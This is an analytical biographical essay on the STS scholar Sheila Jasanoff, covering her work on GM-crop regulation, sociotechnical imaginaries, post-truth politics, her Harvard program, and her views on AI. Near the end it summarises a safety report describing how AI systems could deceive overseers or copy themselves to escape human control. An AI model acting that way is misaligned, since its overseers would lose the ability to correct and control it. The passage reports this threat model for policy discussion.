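The United States, Canada and Argentina took the European Union to the World Trade Organization in 2003 over its delays in approving GM crops. They argued that risk assessments had shown the crops to be safe, so the delays were an illegal barrier to trade. Jasanoff and four other scholars, including the lawyer David Winickoff and the sociologist Brian Wynne, submitted a brief as *amici curiae*, outsiders who offer a court their advice.

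In her Holberg Prize lecture, *Democracy in an Unknowable World*, Jasanoff (2022) recalls the argument that the complaining countries had defined risk too narrowly and too early. It held that a full assessment would also consider what happens when large-scale industrial farming displaces another way of life, such as small organic farms. She later named the principle "epistemic subsidiarity". Subsidiarity is the rule that a union should leave decisions to the lowest level of government that can handle them. Jasanoff extends it to methods of reasoning, so that international bodies would need good grounds before replacing a country's own way of judging risk.

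Jasanoff says that telling the WTO the crops' arrival was undemocratic would have got the scholars "precisely nowhere", so they kept to the language of the WTO's own legal texts. In 2006 the WTO panel ruled against the European Union, mainly because of undue delay, and said it had not needed to take the outside briefs into account.

In 2015 the European Union let its member states decide whether to grow GM crops that it had authorized, and Jasanoff sees this as acceptance, in effect, of her principle. She is only partly right. A country can refuse a crop for reasons such as land use or farm policy, but its reasons may not conflict with the Union's assessment of environmental risk. The Union therefore kept a single scientific judgment of safety, which the brief had questioned. There is also no evidence that the brief influenced the change, which followed years of deadlock among European governments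 over GM crops.

### Sociotechnical imaginaries

In the WTO case, the two sides disagreed about both risk and the kind of farming they wanted in the future. Jasanoff had begun to study such visions of the future directly. In 2007 she received a National Science Foundation grant to compare these "sociotechnical imaginaries" across countries, and in 2009 she and Sang-Hyun Kim published *Containing the Atom*, a comparison of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea.

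The United States and South Korea both built many reactors, but their leaders described nuclear power differently. American officials presented the state as a responsible regulator that would keep a dangerous technology under control. South Korean leaders presented nuclear power as a way to develop a poor country and make it strong and self-reliant. Jasanoff and Kim defined sociotechnical imaginaries as collectively imagined forms of social life and order that appear in a nation's scientific and technological projects.

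*Dreamscapes of Modernity* (2015), which they edited together, no longer limited imaginaries to nations. It defined an imaginary as a vision of a desirable future that a group shares, institutions keep stable and members perform in public. The vision rests on a shared understanding of the social order that science and technology can bring about and that will support them in turn. Under this definition, companies, professions and social movements could have imaginaries too. An inventor's dream becomes an imaginary only when others adopt it and build it into institutions.

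Jasanoff (2010) had already applied the word beyond the nation in an article on climate change. She argued that scientific assessments had established climate change as a global fact but separated it from the local experience through which people give meaning to weather and land.

Benedict Anderson, Charles Taylor and Arjun Appadurai had written influential accounts of how societies imagine themselves, and Jasanoff told Pickersgill that science and technology had little or no place in them. Her concept of sociotechnical imaginaries adds both, but it can lead to circular reasoning. A scholar who infers a country's imaginary from its nuclear policy cannot then use the imaginary to explain the policy. Comparing countries that have the same technology but different policies helps, because it shows that the technology did not determine the policy. The scholar still needs separate evidence of the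 imaginary, preferably from before the policy was adopted.

### Two later books

*The Ethics of Invention* (2016) argues that technologies govern people much as laws do, by permitting some ways of living and closing off others, but that citizens have far less say in technologies than in laws. Jasanoff criticizes three common beliefs that excuse this: that technology follows its own course, that only experts can manage it, and that its harms are merely unintended consequences. She wants the public to discuss the purposes of an invention before it becomes too established to change.

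*Can Science Make Sense of Life?* (2019) applies a similar argument to biology. Since the discovery of DNA's structure, biologists have learned to read and rewrite genes, and some have spoken as if this gave them the authority to say what life means. Jasanoff argues that law, ethics and politics have an equal claim to answer that question. In Iqbal's interview, she recalls hearing a scientist say that it was already possible to engineer people to need much less sleep. The people working on the genes, she says, were not asking what a sleepless society would be like.

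### Relativism and "post-truth" politics

Critics of science and technology studies (STS) ask why anyone should believe a climate scientist over someone who denies climate change if people make facts through social processes. Scientists raised this objection in the "science wars" of the 1990s. It returned after 2016, when commentators began to speak of "post-truth" politics, in which feeling or loyalty counts for more than facts. In *STS as Science or Politics?* (2017), Harry Collins, Robert Evans and Martin Weinel argued that STS and post-truth politics clearly resonated with each other, whether or not the field had helped to cause it.

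Jasanoff calls herself a constructivist, according to Social Science Bites (2022), but denies that this makes every opinion equally good. She told Iqbal that social construction concerns how things came to be as they are. Nobody had to build the Hubble telescope, so one can ask why people did. Things are real, she said, but an "infrastructure" supports the descriptions of reality that matter to people. This account works well for telescopes but less well for whether a vaccine prevents a disease, because people choose to run the trial but do not choose its result.

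In *No Funeral Bells* (2017), Jasanoff and her Harvard colleague Hilton Simmet objected that "post-truth" implies an earlier age when politics rested on agreed facts, and they doubted that such an age had existed. They argued that facts used in policy depend on earlier choices about whose experience matters and which questions to investigate, so disputes about facts are often also disputes about values. They proposed making governments explain who produced the facts, in response to which concerns, and what chance others had to debate them.

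Jasanoff later turned this demand into a checklist, which appears in Harvard Magazine's *What Makes a Fact, According to a Harvard Social Scientist*. Its seven questions are who set the experts' questions, who claims to know, on what authority, with what evidence, under what oversight, with what room for opposing views, and with what means of settling disagreements.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore holds that democracies need a standard of correctness that does not depend on their own procedures. Jasanoff (2022), in *The Discontents of Truth & Trust in 21st Century America*, asks where people would find such a standard. She argues that they must first agree on how to establish facts, and that without this agreement disputes persist or return. Her argument explains why stating the scientific consensus more forcefully often fails to persuade, but it does not answer Landemore, because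 people can agree on a procedure and still reach a false conclusion.

Jasanoff's Holberg lecture has the same weakness. In it, she endorses the view that a fact is "simply a statement with which no one any longer disagrees", while admitting that such a statement may be overconfident or untested. By that definition, a few stubborn deniers could stop something from being a fact, and an error everyone shared would count as a fact.

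Jasanoff uses the French microbiologist Didier Raoult, who promoted hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19, to show how hard it can be to tell a rogue from a responsible expert. Raoult had excellent credentials and a seat on France's COVID-19 committee. Under her checklist, his authority would have counted in his favor but his evidence would not have. In 2020, large trials found that the drug did not help hospitalized patients.

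## The Harvard program, her honors and her present work, including on AI

Jasanoff published all of these later books after moving to Harvard in 1998 as a professor of science and public policy. Jay Jasanoff rejoined the university's linguistics department at the same time.

### The program at the Kennedy School

Harvard had historians of science, but Jasanoff writes in *The Road to STS* that, unlike Cornell and MIT, it had no long tradition of studying contemporary science and technology. At Cornell she had joined an existing program and later taken over its endowed directorship. She founded Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society in 2002 with the support of Joseph Nye, then dean of the Kennedy School, Harvard's school of public policy. She chose the older American name deliberately, telling Pickersgill that "society" in the title underlines what she sees as the ultimate reason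 for the field.

She admits that the practical difficulties surprised her, but she has not described them in detail, writing that the history "will have to be told in some other time and place." She has named other social scientists as one obstacle. She told Iqbal that scientists and engineers are easier to talk to about STS, while her social science colleagues are harder to persuade that it has anything new to offer. Cornell's sociologists had reacted in much the same way.

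Jasanoff does not explain in either account why Harvard has a program and not a department. Cornell had turned its program into a department partly because the program, unusually, had its own professors. Harvard seems to have had no such reason, since Jasanoff's chair was in the Kennedy School. The location also suited her because, she told Iqbal, working in a policy school continued the interest in regulation and power she had developed as a lawyer.

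Doctoral students from other Harvard disciplines can take STS as a secondary field. The Kennedy School also has an STS track within its PhD in public policy, and Harvard's STS Program was inviting applications to it in its *News* by 2017. The track's first three students finished in 2025, according to the program's *2025 Newsletter*. Nicole West Bassoff compared American cities that tried to become "smart" in the 2010s. Pariroo Rattan studied street vendors in a New Delhi market who took up digital payments and biometric identification even though the systems often broke down. Hilton Simmet, who had written about "post-truth" politics with Jasanoff, compared how leading economists in the United States, France and India developed scientific methods for translating political ideas of justice and inequality into public policy. Jasanoff sat on all three committees, and her influence shows in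 the comparisons between places and the attention to what people expect from technology. All three found postdoctoral posts.

The program reaches more people through its fellowships, some of which carry no stipend, than through the three doctorates. In November 2026 Harvard's STS Program listed 13 people under *Current Fellows*, including a sociologist who studies embryo screening, an anthropologist of climate change, and doctoral students from universities in Kraków and São Paulo. Eleven undergraduates joined a separate fellowship in autumn 2025. The program also runs a regular lunchtime seminar, a public lecture series and a summer school, which in 2025 paired 13 junior scholars with 13 visiting faculty members.

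Jasanoff, now in her eighties, still directs the program and holds the Pforzheimer chair, according to Harvard Kennedy School. Harvard Law School also lists her as an affiliated professor for 2026–2027. She serves on advisory boards at McGill, Cambridge and the National Academy of Sciences, and on the governing board of the McQuillan Institute for Science, Technology and the Human Future, which held its launch symposium in October 2024. The institute supports the program's summer school and public lectures. This arrangement leaves the program more vulnerable than Cornell's department, which had its own professors to continue its work when she left.

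### The Science and Democracy Network

Jasanoff started the Science and Democracy Network in the same year as the program by inviting about three dozen friends and colleagues. She wanted a community of scholars who study how democracies govern science and technology. When she spoke to Pickersgill in February 2015, she said its membership had grown roughly tenfold and could reach a thousand "if we let it."

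The network holds a meeting every year with no parallel sessions, so everyone hears every paper. Its members work on different subjects and periods, but Jasanoff says they share the kind of question they ask. This was her answer to a weakness she saw in STS, where scholars specialized narrowly without learning the history of their field. She wanted the network to be "one heavy strand" in STS, not to take it over.

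The 24th meeting, held at Harvard in August 2025, drew just over 60 people, including the summer school's students. That is far fewer than the membership she had claimed ten years earlier. Several hundred people could hardly all discuss one another's papers, so a small meeting suits the format, but the low turnout also suggests that many members take part only occasionally.

### Honors

Jasanoff's *Curriculum Vitae* runs to more than two dozen fellowships and honors, and it stops a year before the largest one. These are the main ones:

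| Year | Honor | Awarding body | What it recognizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | John Desmond Bernal Prize | Society for Social Studies of Science | Distinguished contributions to STS |
| 2010 | Guggenheim Fellowship | John Simon Guggenheim Memorial Foundation | Past achievement and promise, with money for a new project |
| 2017 | Reimar Lüst Award | Alexander von Humboldt Foundation, Germany | Scholarship that strengthens academic and cultural ties with Germany |
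| 2018 | Albert O. Hirschman Prize | Social Science Research Council, New York | Outstanding international and interdisciplinary social science |
| 2021 | Election to membership | American Philosophical Society, Philadelphia | Extraordinary achievement in any field of learning |
| 2022 | Holberg Prize | Government of Norway | Outstanding research in the humanities, social science, law or theology |

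Only the Bernal Prize comes from her own field. The Hirschman Prize is the most surprising of the six, given her remark about social scientists, because a leading social science organization awarded it. Political scientists had already honored her in 1998, when a section of the American Political Science Association gave *Science at the Bar* its Don K. Price book award. In 2021, Harvard gave her a prize for mentoring graduate students.

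Jasanoff received the Holberg Prize "for her groundbreaking research in science and technology studies," which covers her work as a whole rather than a particular book or theory. The Norwegian parliament established the prize in 2003, and it is worth six million kroner. She told Iqbal that she had not heard of it until the phone call from Norway. In her Holberg lecture, she called the messages saying she deserved the prize "heartwarming but also fundamentally wrong," since many of her peers deserved it equally.

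She planned to spend the money on the Science and Democracy Network. She told Iqbal that she wanted the network to support young scholars' work as well as hold meetings, especially in countries that could not afford to send people.

### Technologies of humility

Much of Jasanoff's recent public work, including her remarks on AI, draws on an idea she set out in a 2003 article in the journal *Minerva*. She argued that governments rely too heavily on predictive methods such as risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis. She called these "technologies of hubris" because they appear to offer control while leaving out what their users cannot measure. She wanted to keep these methods but add "technologies of humility", ways of making policy that take account of what experts do not know and involve the people affected. These begin with four questions, about framing, vulnerability, distribution and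 learning.

Framing concerns the purpose of a policy and how officials define the problem. In her interview with Iqbal, Jasanoff gave the example of hunger. Researchers who start from the laboratory may look for crops that survive drought, and then for ways to make them acceptable to the public. If they started from a hungry community instead, they might ask why its people live in a "food desert", a place with little good food for sale, and would probably arrive at a different remedy.

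The question about vulnerability is who may get hurt, and why them. Risk assessors often sort people by physical traits such as age. Jasanoff adds their history, where they live and the strength of their social ties, which affect how well they withstand a disaster. The question about distribution is who will gain from a new technology and who will lose, and she wants people to ask it before the technology reaches the market.

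Learning is complicated because people can draw different lessons from the same event. Jasanoff had edited a book on the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The company blamed sabotage by a worker, while its critics blamed poor design and maintenance. Investigators who look for a single cause may settle on the one that requires the least of the people in charge, so she wants those affected to help interpret what happened.

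In a Boston Review forum on the COVID-19 pandemic, Jasanoff argued that humility should be a collective practice and not only a personal attitude. She has also connected humility with public trust. To regain that trust, she writes in *The Discontents of Truth & Trust in 21st Century America*, experts need to listen to dissenting voices and admit where science falls short rather than insist on its authority.

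The four questions are useful for finding what a technical assessment has missed, but they provide no rule for when an official should stop asking. A long public consultation can leave people exposed to a hazard, just as the wait for more studies did in the Alar case.

### The genome editing observatory

Jasanoff's most ambitious attempt to put these ideas into practice concerned genome editing, the use of tools such as CRISPR to change DNA at chosen points. If scientists edit an embryo, the person it becomes can pass the changes on to their descendants. She told Iqbal that existing debates treat the technology as inevitable and discuss only how to protect people from its risks. She wanted people to consider first what purposes would justify using it.

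In 2018 she and Ben Hurlbut of Arizona State University published a proposal in *Nature* for a global observatory for genome editing. Later that year the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genomes he had edited as embryos, which made the issue much more urgent. The John Templeton Foundation gave Jasanoff a grant in 2020, and she directed the Global Observatory for Genome Editing with Hurlbut, Krishanu Saha and Jacob Moses. Its purpose was to bring in views that scientific committees tend to leave out, and it did not monitor laboratories.

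The project's final year ended with a three-day summit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in May 2025. National science academies had hosted three earlier summits on human genome editing. Jasanoff and her colleagues meant theirs to complement these by starting from different understandings of what it means to be human, rather than from the latest breakthrough as a scientific meeting would. More than 45 speakers took part, including members of religious and disability groups. The organizing committee then called for a Charter on Emerging Technologies and Human Dignity, and *The CRISPR Journal* published 18 related pieces.

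The summit's organizers heard from a wider range of people than a scientific committee would, but they chose the speakers and wrote the closing statement themselves. The first item on Jasanoff's own checklist for judging experts is who set their questions, and here a small group of academics did. The charter is also only a proposal, and it would need support from governments or professional bodies to restrain anyone.

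### What she has said about AI

Jasanoff was wary of machine learning before ChatGPT appeared. In October 2022 Iqbal asked her which technologies posed the largest existential risks. She said she generally avoided predictions, noting that people had once worried about car accidents, not carbon emissions. But she named machine learning among the technologies that deserve scrutiny because they "morph without control."

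Her first longer statement was *What worries us about AI?*, an essay for HKS Magazine in 2023. That spring the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, had called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Critics said nobody could enforce such a pause and it would hold back useful work. Jasanoff did not think a moratorium was the right solution, but she thought its critics were defending an American habit of leaving companies to regulate themselves until a plausible threat appears. She thought this approach might work for relatively self-contained products such as vaccines, but expected it to fail for AI, which has many uses and changes quickly.

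Jasanoff gave a lecture at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg on November 1, 2023, according to the Holberg Prize's program for *The South Africa Conversations 2023*. In the abstract, which appears in the Holberg Prize's *Constitutions 2.0*, she argued that knowledge and technology now circulate across borders and are changing politics by altering the boundaries of the self, the time scale on which governments act, and the relation between knowledge and power. She therefore called for constitutional thinking that reaches beyond single states. She also wanted to hear other ideas of progress, especially from the Global South, because the people who create digital technology and the people who live with it often have different interests.

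At the end of that month her program opened a three-day conference on AI and democracy. The speakers listed on a poster from Harvard's STS Program included Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute whose moratorium she had rejected.

She made her fullest remarks on AI in April 2024, on the Harvard Gazette's podcast *Harvard Thinking*, with the computer scientist Martin Wattenberg and the statistician Susan Murphy. After decades of studying risk, she said, she was struck by "how inexplicit this idea of threat is." News reports and fiction linked AI with extinction but gave little detail about how it would happen. She asked whether people imagined that AI systems would seize nuclear arsenals or displace the human capacity to think. The promised benefits, by contrast, were specific, and this imbalance troubled her.

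The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 is much more explicit. Its roughly 100 contributors, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covered criminal and military misuse, including help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, as well as malfunctions and wider harms such as job losses. They also explained how people could lose control of an AI system. The system would need certain abilities, such as deceiving its overseers or copying itself to other computers, and would have to use them against human control, either because someone told it to or because its training had produced goals nobody intended. They also described a slower route, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they stop exercising real oversight.

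These two routes closely match the two possibilities Jasanoff had raised. The experts disagreed about how likely they were, but her complaint, whether or not it is fair to films and headlines, no longer applies to the specialist literature. The other half of her argument has lasted better, because describing a threat clearly does not settle who will pay to watch for it. She said that America invests in accelerators and neglects brakes, and when Wattenberg recommended close observation of AI's effects, she asked who would be responsible for the monitoring.

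Her point about brakes is in some tension with her rejection of the moratorium a year earlier, since a pause is the most obvious brake. She could reply that a six-month delay would achieve little unless someone had decided how to use the time.

She was also skeptical of treating ethics as an add-on to technical work. Wattenberg described a Harvard scheme that puts short philosophy modules in computer science courses. Jasanoff recalled a meeting on nanotechnology where someone asked for a single case of bioethics stopping a line of research, and nobody could name one. She preferred to ask first what makes a good society and then whether a technology helps.

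Murphy designs algorithms that send suggestions to people with health problems, and her main concern is not to overburden them. Jasanoff admired this but returned to her question about framing. She asked whether a society worried about obesity should only nudge patients toward better food, or should also discuss how packaged "Lunchables" get into children's lunchboxes. Murphy agreed that money pushes research in certain directions, though a scientist who designs a health app can do little about the food industry.

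When they discussed jobs, Wattenberg mentioned a study in which ChatGPT helped less skilled workers more than highly skilled ones, which might reduce inequality. Jasanoff asked whether the result might instead mean that the software could replace the less skilled workers. She said that machine looms had displaced weavers at the lower end of the trade, and that hand-loomed silk is now a luxury for the rich. The study's result is consistent with both outcomes, because a tool that improves someone's work may still lead an employer to hire fewer people. Jasanoff encouraged listeners to experiment playfully with AI, but also to ask who designed and owns it, what happens to their data, and whom it might take resources from.

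In November 2025 she gave three lectures at Oxford on law, science and technology. According to the abstracts in the University of Oxford's *The Clarendon Law Lectures 2025-26*, she disputes the idea of "law lag", which holds that law cannot keep pace with technology and that innovators should therefore regulate themselves. She argues that law already contains ideas about progress that lead courts and regulators to defer to innovators in some cases but not others. The digital sphere is one of her examples. Her argument explains why governments sometimes choose to wait, but law can still lag, because companies can release new AI models faster than most legislatures can pass a statute.

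Her public statements in 2026 have addressed AI less directly. In August Olivia Farrar of Harvard Magazine introduced an interview with her by listing AI among the scientific subjects that politics increasingly shapes, but Jasanoff spoke about information technology more generally. She said that wider access to information does not give citizens influence, because intellectual property rights close off many areas of knowledge and online platforms sort people into separate groups.

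The American Philosophical Society scheduled her lecture on a constitution for the 21st century for October 29, 2026, with a response from Linda Greenhouse. The society's announcement, *A Constitution for the 21st Century*, concerns technologies for managing "data, genes, and climate" and does not mention AI by name. According to the announcement, people decide about these technologies largely outside democratic processes, and science and technology have "supplanted democracy in ordering our lives." That is a stronger claim than her complaint in *The Ethics of Invention* that citizens have too little say in technology.
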